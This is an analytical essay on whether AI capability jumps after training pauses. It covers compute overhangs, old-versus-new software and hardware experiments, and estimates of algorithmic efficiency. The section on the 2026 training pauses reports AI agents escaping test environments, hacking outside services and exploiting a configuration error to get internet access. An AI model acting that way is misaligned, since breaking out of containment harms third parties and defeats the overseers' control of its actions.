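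But pre-training still worked. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models to estimate how much benchmark scores should rise with compute. The models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and Meta had released them within eight months, too short a time for methods to improve much. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the estimate implied, but OpenAI could by then get the same improvement far more cheaply.

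The cheaper method was post-training, the later stage that includes the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Until 2024 most developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. They then learned to use post-training so well that tripling it helped at least as much as tripling pre-training. Epoch AI gives an illustration with round numbers:

- Old method: $200 million of pre-training + $2 million of post-training
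- New method: $20 million of pre-training + $2 million of post-training, for about the same performance

Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark. It says OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 because post-training a model that large would have needed more experiments, suitable data and time, and competitors were already taking customers.

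The best ECI score kept rising at the faster pace that began in 2024, and Epoch AI finds that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by about 40% from October of that year. So developers can spend less on the final training run and still advance quickly, at least for a while, though they were not short of compute overall. Epoch AI estimates from projected figures that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of this spending was on compute for testing ideas.

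A rule against training runs larger than GPT-4.5's would not have stopped GPT-5. Some progress continues under such a cap, so a pause that limits only the final training run may leave developers with less catching up to do afterwards than one that also stops research. It may also leave them with better methods to use in larger runs once the cap is lifted.

Epoch AI in effect forecast the release of a compute overhang even without a rule. Companies had kept building data centres while training runs stayed modest, so the available compute grew relative to the size of a run. Post-training couldn't keep growing at its old speed for much more than a year, and Epoch AI thought large training runs might then come back "with a vengeance". A year later the best scores were still close to a straight line, with no visible burst. But Epoch AI's table doesn't include training compute for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5,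 so it's unclear whether OpenAI had used the built-up compute gradually or still had it.

### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Soon afterwards OpenAI found signs that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

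OpenAI had suspended many research jobs that let models run code or reach the internet, and a significant number had still not restarted by 18 August. The largest run resumed on 28 August, according to the company's later statement *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had suspended, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

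OpenAI's next halt was broader but shorter. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed on 1 October after blocking internet access and fixing flaws that its own agents had found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the pause lasted 11 days.

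OpenAI kept releasing new products throughout the halt. Its list of releases dates GPT-6 Sol and Luna to 22 September, two days after the halt began, and GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September. OpenAI must have done most or all of the training for these models before it stopped. It released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and on 5 November it gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it says finish hard tasks with less output, according to *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* on the Turkish technology site Webtekno.

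Nothing in this list looks like a jump in capability after a pause. Much of what OpenAI advertised was lower prices. It described GPT-6.1 Sol as close to Astra at a fifth of the price, and charged 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for the first Astra. GPT-6 Cyber got OpenAI's highest rating for hacking risk, one level above its predecessor's, but OpenAI had already warned in August, before the September halt, that Astra might be that dangerous.

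### How long a pause would have to last

The absence of a burst is almost no evidence against an overhang, because the pauses were too short. At 15 ECI points a year, slightly above Epoch AI's current trend, two weeks of progress amounts to 0.6 points and 11 days to 0.5. Even if OpenAI had lost that progress and then recovered it in a single day, the jump would have been too small to detect in the index.

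Scores change by more than this when Epoch AI recalculates them. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.35 in Epoch AI's data from May 2026 and 161.71 in a later version, although the model had not changed. Across 22 models from 2026, the average change between the two versions was about 0.8 points. New models' scores also vary around the trend. Epoch AI's trend predicted GPT-6 Astra's score with a 90% range 8.8 points wide. The table converts these errors into pause lengths.

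| Source of error | ECI points | Pause worth as many points |
|---|---|---|
| Average change after recalculation | 0.8 | 3 weeks |
| Change for GPT-5.5 Pro | 2.4 | 2 months |
| From the predicted score to the bottom of the 90% range | 3.3 | 2.6 months |
| Full width of the 90% range | 8.8 | 7 months |

Suppose all leading developers stop making progress for a while, then release a new model. If they have fully caught up, its score should fall within the range around the old trend. If they have not caught up at all, that range moves down by the points lost during the pause. After a 2.6-month pause, a model from developers who had not caught up would have only about an even chance of scoring below the old range. After a seven-month pause, the two ranges would no longer overlap, so one new model would probably be enough to tell full catch-up from none. If developers regained half the lost points,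 the pause would have to last about 14 months to distinguish that result from both full catch-up and none.

These figures are optimistic because they assume a complete halt at every leading company and a steady trend before it. If only one company stops, its rivals continue to set records, and the company can learn from them. Even in normal times, the gap between record-setting models can be long. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra were 86 days apart, about six times the length of OpenAI's August pause.

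Slower improvement in OpenAI's models after the restart would also be hard to interpret, because the company's new safeguards could be the cause. OpenAI resumed training with stricter isolation and much more monitoring. In August, it estimated that the monitoring would add roughly 20% to the compute needed for the model use it monitors.

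## Old and new software tested on old and new hardware

The pauses of 2026 were too short to show how much a developer gains from hardware that improves in the meantime. For older kinds of software, experimenters can test this directly by running a program from one period on a computer from another. There are four combinations, and each resembles a different history:

| | Old computer | New computer |
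|---|---|---|
| **Old program** | The state of the art when a pause begins | A pause that stopped research but not chips |
| **New program** | A pause that stopped chips but not research | No pause |

Testing old and new programs on both old and new computers separates the gains from software and hardware, which are hard to separate statistically because the two normally improve together. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes between 49% and 94% of the progress in fields such as chess, Go and weather prediction to computing power, but an estimate like this can easily include gains that came from better programs. The direct comparison is also imperfect, because researchers who had only old computers might never have written the new program.

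### Chess programs on slower and faster computers

Deep Blue used 30 ordinary processors and 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a LessWrong post by hippke, calculates how small a computer could have done the same running Stockfish 8, a chess program released in 2016.

Hippke simulated old machines by running Stockfish 8 on a modern computer with a limit on how many positions it could examine. It played 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and against older programs, which tied the results to existing ratings. Hippke then used published speed tests to match each limit to a processor and a year.

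At 2019 speeds, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level, 2,850, when it ran at about 68 million instructions per second. An Intel 486 processor from 1994 could do about 70 million, so a desktop computer sold three years before Deep Blue's win was fast enough to run Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level. Compared with the best desktop programs of each period, Stockfish 8 was worth at most slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

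Hippke puts the error in the compute estimates below 50%, which hardly matters next to a factor of 100. The dates may be wrong by up to two years, so the three-year lead over Deep Blue is less certain. The comparison with Kasparov also assumes that a rating earned against other programs would hold against a human champion. Hippke gave the slowed-down program a modern amount of memory, but later found that memory changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points.

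The gap shrinks on computers much slower than the 486, because even an excellent program can't do much with very few operations. The gap is also smaller for programs that suit modern hardware. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, can beat programs like Stockfish 8 on a modern machine. On a 200 MHz Pentium it reaches a rating of about 3,000, but Stockfish 8 reaches the same rating with half the compute.

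In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for an experiment that convincingly answered the question. He was particularly interested in tests of old programs on new machines. Hippke ran such a test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), first matching Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against the modern engine Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which showed that Rebel was worse but not by how much.

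Hippke therefore used two more closely matched programs, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Over the same eight years, a good processor costing less than $1,000 became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. This gives two annual rates:

- Software: 32^(1/8) = about 1.54
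- Hardware: 8^(1/8) = about 1.30

Better software was thus worth 54% more compute each year, while processors improved by 30%.

Hippke's own estimate, based on ratings, credits algorithms with 50% to 70% of the gap between the two Stockfish versions. With eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points. That is enough to close 50% of the 379-point gap on a list that compares many programs, or 30% of the 631-point gap in the Stockfish team's tests, in which new versions play old ones.

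The 631-point gap is inflated because tests between versions of the same program exaggerate the difference. The calculation also seems to understate software's contribution. If both versions ran on equal hardware, as one would expect in the team's tests, the whole gap comes from software, and the gain from faster processors should be added to it. Counting doublings of compute avoids both problems. Software's factor of 32 is five doublings and hardware's factor of eight is three, so software contributed five-eighths of the total, or about 63%.

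All of these results come from games of 30 seconds or less. Hippke expects similar results in longer games but hadn't tested any. The factor of 32 could well be different there, because extra computing time helps a chess program less when it already has plenty.

### Logic problems on a computer from 1999

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new programs on both old and new computers, after collecting the old computers from friends and colleagues. The programs solve the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which is to determine whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true.

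The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor from 1999, and the new one was a server from 2019. Each program, or solver, had 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many it solved.

| Solver | Year | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| **Average of old solvers** | | **53** | **80** |
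| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| **Average of new solvers** | | **94** | **191** |

Old solvers on the old computer solved 53 problems. Switching only the computer raised that to 80, and switching only the solvers raised it to 94. New solvers on the new computer solved 191, a gain of 138 problems, which is about twice the sum of the separate gains of 27 and 41.

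How much of the progress came from hardware therefore depends on which solvers are used. The old solvers solved 27 more problems on the faster computer, and the new ones solved 97 more.

The size of the jump after a pause depends on whether the pause stopped software research or hardware progress. If all research on solvers had stopped around 2000 while chips kept improving, developers with old solvers and new computers would have recovered 27 of the 138 problems on the day the pause ended, about a fifth of the lost progress. If researchers had kept working but had no computers faster than those of 1999, they would have been 97 problems short when the pause ended. New computers would have closed that gap immediately, and it amounts to about 70% of two decades of progress.

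That second calculation assumes that researchers would have written the same solvers on slow computers, which is doubtful. MapleSat won a major solver competition in 2019 and solved the most problems on the new computer, but it was the worst of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues don't have a good explanation, though they suspect that heavy tuning for modern hardware was partly responsible. Researchers who had only 1999 computers would have had little reason to develop a solver like MapleSat.

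The size of the extra gain also depends on the problems and the scoring. Fichte and colleagues rejected one early collection because a modern solver finished almost every problem in under a second, and they rejected recent competition problems because some were too large for the old computer. They also counted how many problems at least one solver in each group could solve. By that count, old solvers solved 87 problems on the old computer and 124 on the new one, while new solvers solved 124 on the old computer and 198 on the new one. The extra gain from combining new software with new hardware is then a third of the total gain instead of half.

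How much a faster computer helps depends heavily on the method. With twenty years of hardware progress, Grasp solved three more problems and siege solved 56 more. The difference is clearer among solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote to represent the methods of different periods, without special tricks for particular hardware. One used the leading method of the early 1990s, which tries values for the variables and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It did not benefit from the newer hardware, solving six problems on the old computer and four on the new one. Another used the method that replaced it, which also records the cause of each contradiction to avoid repeating it. This solver went from 31 problems to 98.

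### Optimisation problems that old programs can't solve

Optimisation programs find the cheapest or most profitable plan that satisfies a list of constraints. In linear programming, every quantity in the plan can be a fraction. In mixed-integer programming, some must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send, which makes the problems much harder to solve.

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues couldn't test new programs on old hardware, because the new programs don't work on the old 32-bit computers. They ran old and new programs on one modern computer, and measured the hardware gain separately by running an old program on both a Pentium III and the modern computer. For each problem, they used the fastest program available in each period.

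| | Gain over about 20 years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20 times | 16% |
| Linear programming software | 9 times | 12% |
| Mixed-integer software | 50 times | 22% |

Hardware and software together made linear programming about 180 times faster and mixed-integer programming about 1,000 times faster.

These averages cover only problems that both old and new programs could solve within a day. One standard collection of 240 mixed-integer problems included 149 that none of the old programs could solve in a day, even on the modern computer. The new programs solved these in 104 seconds on average. The speed-up on these problems is unknown because the old programs never finished. Koch and colleagues show that the overall speed-up can be anything from 37 to 8,125, depending on the time limit and the penalty for failure.

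The old programs solved only 14 more mixed-integer problems when they could run for a day instead of two hours. On linear problems, they could solve almost everything that the new programs could, given enough time and memory. Faster chips can therefore make up for missing research on linear problems, but mostly not on mixed-integer ones.

When the creators of one very large linear problem published it in 2008, no program could solve it. In 2009 someone solved it in 139 days, and about ten years later newer programs on a much larger computer took 16.5 hours. Koch and colleagues describe this as a common pattern, especially in mixed-integer programming. Better algorithms nearly always make the first solution possible. Algorithms and hardware then both reduce the solving time until the problem is easy, after which only better hardware reduces it further.

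Old programs also cannot take advantage of some new hardware. A higher clock speed makes any program faster, but a program usually has to be redesigned to benefit from extra processor cores. Graphics chips had been widely available for about a decade by 2020, yet Koch and colleagues knew of no leading optimisation program that used them. The chips are best at dense blocks of arithmetic, while these programs work mainly with tables of numbers that are almost all zero. Researchers have since found ways to use graphics chips for linear programming, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes this as a source of continuing progress. If chips changed this much during a pause in AI research, developers might need time to learn to use the new ones well.

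### A survey of 113 problems

Software for chess, SAT and optimisation may have improved unusually fast, because each field has had regular contests or benchmarks and people who worked on the same kind of program for decades. In 2010 the US president's science advisers wrote that in many areas, better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, point out that the evidence for this claim came only from linear programming.

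"How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?" (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses more than 1,137 research papers to trace how the best algorithm improved for each of 113 types of problem taken from 57 textbooks. It measures the number of steps an algorithm needs in the worst case, and how that number grows with the amount of data. No programs were run for the study.

Around half of the 113 barely improved. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because the number of steps grew exponentially in the old algorithm but far more slowly in its replacement. The results also depend on how much data the algorithm has to process.

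| Size of problem | Share that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million items | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion items | 43% | 28% |

One of the 113 problems is to find the unbroken stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The obvious method, from 1977, takes about *n*³ steps for a list of *n* numbers. By 1982 researchers had found one that takes about *n* steps. For a list of a million numbers, the count falls from 10¹⁸ steps to 10⁶, a trillionfold gain in five years. For a list of 100, the gain is ten thousandfold. Since faster computers let people work on longer lists, hardware progress makes a better algorithm more valuable.

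There has been no such improvement on this problem since 1982, and none is possible, because a program has to read every number at least once. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that around half of a set of important problems have reached a similar limit, with algorithms whose step counts can't grow any more slowly. For these problems, there is little left to discover, however much hardware is available. Nobody knows where the corresponding limit is for AI.

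Sherry and Thompson looked only at algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which excludes most of machine learning. Li and colleagues extended the survey to methods that accept some error. They found large theoretical gains for only about a fifth of 118 problems, though some of those gains were enormous. Progress was again very uneven, so we can't judge from a few famous examples how much better AI algorithms might become.

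*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), an earlier survey, found less variation, perhaps because it covered fewer areas. It estimated that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. The improvements were mostly small, and progress was fairly smooth over the years, whereas Sherry and Thompson found large, infrequent steps. These findings are compatible because a program combines many algorithms, so a big improvement in one may make only a modest difference to the whole.

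### Why the potential went unused

Old computers could have done much more in chess, SAT and mixed-integer programming than anyone got out of them at the time, which is an overhang in the broad sense. A 486 that could run Stockfish 8 was on sale in 1994, 22 years before the program came out. The ratings of the best chess programs rose over those years, but AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress. Unused potential can therefore exist for decades without causing a burst if researchers learn to use it gradually.

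The experiments measure how good the finished program is, but not how quickly someone could have written it. In optimisation research, Koch and colleagues note that the parts of a program often depend on one another, which is one reason to expect the work to take years. For example, one step that simplifies a problem may allow another to simplify it further. A researcher who thought of the later step too early might have tested it, seen little benefit and dropped it.

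Faster computers would speed up some of this work. The Stockfish team tests new versions by having them play old ones. The modern computer in Hippke's experiment was about 1,400 times as fast as the 486, so a set of test games that took an hour on the modern computer would have taken about two months in 1994. Researchers returning from a pause with much better computers could run experiments faster than their predecessors, but they would still have to think of what to test.

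Swapping programs between computers is less informative for modern AI, because much of what makes a model good comes from training. Hippke points out that training a neural network takes orders of magnitude more compute than running it. A 200 MHz Pentium may be able to run Leela Chess Zero well enough to beat Kasparov, but nobody could have trained the network on such a machine in a reasonable time. Measuring the unused potential of older AI hardware therefore requires comparing how much compute old and new methods need to train a model to the same level of performance.

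## How fast machine learning has become more efficient, estimated from published models

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained popular open-source models and found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. That is an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites their finding that a translation model from 2017 also matched one from 2014 with 61 times less compute, a gain of nearly four times a year.

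Retraining models is a lot of work, and it covers only the performance levels that someone decides to test. Most other estimates use models that developers have already published.

### The part that compute doesn't explain

An analyst collects models with a known release date, training compute and performance, then estimates how much performance normally rises with compute. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships of this kind, which they call scaling laws. If a newer model does better than the scaling law predicts for its compute, the analyst credits the difference to better algorithms.

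Economists measure productivity in much the same way. They take the growth in a country's output, subtract what growth in labour and capital should have contributed, and call the rest the Solow residual, after Robert Solow. The residual includes the effects of anything left unmeasured, such as better-educated workers, although people often treat it as technological progress. The AI residual has the same weakness, because it doesn't separate the effect of better training data from that of better algorithms.

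It also has a problem that economists partly avoid. They usually take the weight on capital from capital's share of national income, which is separate information. AI analysts have no such figure. They have to estimate the effect of compute from the models themselves, and the residual is very sensitive to the answer. In the simplest version:

performance = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much extra compute improves performance, and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed to reach a given performance falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b* ÷ *k*).

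### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this method to 231 language models, measuring how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and from Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English. Their scaling law has one term for the number of parameters and another for the amount of training text. They treated better methods as equivalent to having more of both, by a percentage that grows every year. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the performance of models that weren't used to fit it.

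Their preferred estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Two of the same researchers, Erdil and Besiroglu, had earlier estimated a halving time of nine months for image recognition.

The difference between 4.5 and 14.3 months compounds over time, so the table extends each rate over ten years, roughly from the start of 2014 to the end of 2023. The last column assumes that training compute grew a millionfold in that time, as Ho and colleagues estimate. It is in orders of magnitude because the gains from compute and efficiency multiply.

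| Halving time | Gain per year | Gain over ten years | Algorithms' share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 6.3 times | 107 million times | 57% |
| 8.4 months | 2.7 times | 20,000 times | 42% |
| 14.3 months | 1.8 times | 340 times | 30% |

Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiplied effective compute by about 22,000. Combined with a million-fold growth in training compute, that gives a total increase of about 22 billion times. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for 42% of the increase. If training compute had grown ten times more, their share would be 38%, a smaller change than the uncertainty about algorithms produces.

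Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain. The largest gains in the dataset are less than 10,000-fold, partly because hardly anyone in 2014 trained a language model large and inefficient enough for such a comparison. Ho and colleagues also warn that their work offers no compelling evidence that a tiny model with modern methods could match a huge old one. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that gains may depend on the size of the training run.

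One check on the estimate is to measure how much compute later models used to match a particular older one. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, but for Megatron-LM, another model from 2019, halving took 14.9 months. So the choice of older model alone can change the estimated rate by a factor of 2.5.

Ho and colleagues also divided the credit using another method, which averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. This method measures improvement in prediction instead of effective compute. It gives 60% to 95% of the credit to larger models and more data, and 5% to 40% to algorithms. Algorithms account for about 41% of the improvement between a typical language model of 2012 and a better design from 2016, but about 7% between an early transformer, the design behind most current language models, and GPT-3. Ho and colleagues think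 this share fell mainly because developers started spending far more on compute, since they see no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress.

One estimate is that the transformer improved models as much as using about 7.2 times the compute would have, which equals nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. The uncertainty interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7 times, so the effect of even the best-known advance in the field is hard to measure from published results.

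### Estimates from combined benchmarks

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family had four models of different sizes, trained with the same methods and data, so differences in performance within a family should come from compute. They then applied the average *k* to leading models from all developers, except distilled ones.

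Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but the range is from 1 to 50. Most of that uncertainty comes from *k*:

| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly gain that compute doesn't explain | Yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 units | 4 times |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 units | 5 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 units | 20 times |

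A lower *k* raises the estimate in two ways. Compute accounts for less of the progress, which leaves more for algorithms, and a developer would need more compute to match each unit of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. It estimates that the compute needed to reach an already achieved level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. MIRI, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, fitted a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that used training compute most efficiently for their time. Unlike the estimate for 2012 to 2023, this one includes improvements in post-training.

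A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought 16 to 26 times was a reasonable, perhaps slightly high, estimate of the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score. But the commenter thought this overstated algorithmic progress, because developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and later models are more likely to have had reasoning training. A reply argued that reasoning training is algorithmic progress, just as the transformer was. That seems right, but as the reply also pointed out, a reasoning model uses more compute for every answer, so some of the apparent saving in training may just shift compute to answering questions.

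### Falling prices

Prices offer another way to measure efficiency, because they are public even when developers keep training compute secret. According to Genewein and colleagues, *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, and a later estimate by Emberson and Roodman averages a factor of 13 per year.

These prices also fall because chips improve and companies compete. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a narrower result from *The Price of Progress*. For open models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, algorithms reduced the cost by a factor of 3.22 a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75) after subtracting hardware improvements. The estimate comes from a small set of models over about a year and a half.

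Even this corrected figure measures the cost of running a model, not of training one. A developer can spend more on training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times more compute for training can cut the compute needed for each run by about a factor of ten. The price of running a model can therefore fall while training gets less efficient.

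### Differences between developers

The estimates so far mostly treat all developers as equally skilled. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate progress shared by all developers from advantages particular to individual companies. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They used a regression to explain each score by training compute, release period and developer, and treated whatever remained as specific to the model.

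Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the whole study. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 20 months apart, so this is roughly a factor of 3.4 per year. Almost all of the gain came early, since the regression estimates practically the same shared efficiency for models released from October 2023 to June 2024 as for those released afterwards. This flat stretch may partly reflect the exclusion of reasoning models, which arrived in the last period. Mertens and colleagues left them out because they had no data on the compute used for answering.

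Differences between developers were much larger. Some needed up to 61 times less compute than the study's group of small developers to get the same score. Microsoft's advantage was about 60 times, while DeepSeek's was 2.3 times and statistically indistinguishable from none. DeepSeek trained a leading model unusually cheaply, so its result is odd if the figures measure skill at training the most capable models. They may better reflect which developers are good at making small models do well on tests.

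"Secret sauce" also includes better data, fine-tuning and access to a stronger model to learn from. It varies within companies too. After allowing for compute and release date, a developer's models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A company with a reliable secret method would presumably use it more consistently.

At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. They find that growth in compute was enough to explain the entire improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. That finding depends heavily on how much compute GPT-4.5 used. They rely on outside estimates for large proprietary models, and they put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twenty times the 2 × 10²⁶ implied by Epoch AI's comparison with GPT-4. With the lower figure and the rest of their regression unchanged, compute would explain about three-quarters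 of the improvement. When they repeated the analysis without these outside estimates, they still found that compute was the main cause.

### Why the estimates disagree

These are the main estimates, converted to yearly gains where necessary. The yearly gains in the last two rows are averages over the 26 months from January 2023 to March 2025.

| Source | What it holds fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
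| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Accuracy at predicting text | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Score on many benchmarks combined | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | A capability level that others had already reached | 16 to 60 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Science score of an open model, adjusted for hardware | 3.2 times (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | MMLU-Pro score | About 3.4 times |
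| Mertens and colleagues, large developers | A low MMLU-Pro score | About 6 times |
| Mertens and colleagues, all developers | The same low score | About 60 times |

The last three rows use the same test and largely the same models, but their results differ by a factor of nearly 20. For the last two, Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model that could score 15%, a level first passed in January 2023. The compute required fell by a factor of 50 among large developers, and by nearly 8,000 when they included small ones. This method tracks the most efficient model at each point, whereas the shared rate describes the typical one. Among hundreds of models, the most efficient will include some that were unusually well suited to the test or whose compute figures are wrong.

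Catching up is also easier than leading, partly because of distillation. The smallest model from a large developer to pass 15% was Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by shrinking a larger model and then training it to imitate the original. The compute estimate covers only the small model, and the reduction in compute would be much smaller if we also counted the original's training. Ho and colleagues (2025) left out distilled models, which avoids this problem when developers disclose the distillation.

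Data quality is harder to separate from algorithmic improvement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Ho and colleagues said in 2024 that their method couldn't tell the two apart. They also estimated that using longer passages of text as context might account for 10% to 60% of the gain they credited to algorithms. Whether a gain comes from better data or better design makes little difference to a developer, but it matters more for predicting progress during a pause, because cleaning data and designing new architectures may need very different amounts of compute.

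The most basic statistical problem, which experiments with old and new computers avoid, is that training runs grew in the same years that methods improved. Few published models used old methods in huge training runs, and few leading developers publish tiny runs that use the newest methods. Analysts therefore mostly compare small, old runs with large, new ones, and many ways of dividing the credit between larger runs and better methods fit such data about equally well.

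Outsiders often have to guess how much compute a model used, and random errors in those guesses make compute look less important than it is. Because compute rises over time, the regression then attributes some of compute's effect to the passage of time, which can inflate the estimate of algorithmic progress. The bias can also go the other way if the companies with the most chips also have the best methods, because the regression will then attribute some of the methods' effect to compute. According to Epoch AI, relaxing the usual assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

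Tadepalli combines four estimates, giving half the weight to the price-based one, and concludes that efficiency improves by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The average is reasonable for his purpose, but the weights are a judgement, and the estimates measure different things. Applying them to a pause requires first deciding which of those things matters.

### Which rate applies to a pause

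If a government stops training runs from growing but lets research continue, the size of the jump afterwards depends partly on how much more a developer can get from a run of the same size. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that better methods alone add about 0.3 units of capability a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), while the frontier as a whole gains 0.55. GPT-5 scores 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this scale and 20 points above it on ECI, so 0.3 units is about 7 ECI points.

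This progress is better expressed in units of capability than as a multiple of compute. Changing the Llama family raises the estimated yearly efficiency gain from 4-fold to 20-fold, but the estimated yearly capability gain only from 0.26 units to 0.40. The efficiency estimate changes more because calculating it also involves dividing by *k*, which is uncertain. An estimated 20-fold yearly efficiency gain therefore doesn't imply five times as much progress during a pause as an estimated 4-fold gain.

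Estimates of algorithms' share of progress also vary less than estimates of the rates. Algorithms accounted for about 42% of the growth in effective compute for language models up to 2023. For newer models, the central estimate is 0.3 out of 0.55 units, or 55%. Tadepalli uses work by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker to attribute 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons to algorithms, with a range of 31% to 71%. All three results depend on residuals of some kind and could share the same biases, but "about half" is a better starting point than any of the yearly multiples.

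The faster catch-up rates matter if a government caps training runs below the size of the largest existing ones, because developers could use better methods to match the best existing models without breaking the cap. If the cap is a tenth of the compute used to train the best existing model, matching it would take about 28 months if the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, 15 months at a factor of 6, 10 months at 16 and 7 months at 60. At MIRI's rate, such a cap would hold developers back for much less time than at the older estimate.

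Once developers matched the old frontier, progress would probably slow from the catch-up rate towards the frontier rate, because they would have no stronger model to imitate and no proof that the next level was possible. Prices can be used to estimate how many copies of an existing model developers could run for the same money, including copies that help with research, but not how capable the next model would be.

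Even the frontier rate may overstate how fast efficiency would improve during a real pause, because every estimate here comes from years when developers kept getting more compute.

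## Training experiments on whether efficiency gains depend on scale

Researchers could keep raising efficiency on a fixed amount of compute if better methods help equally in training runs of every size. If the best methods help only in larger runs, a freeze on compute would slow algorithmic progress too. Researchers can test this by training small models with and without a method and repeating the comparison at several sizes.

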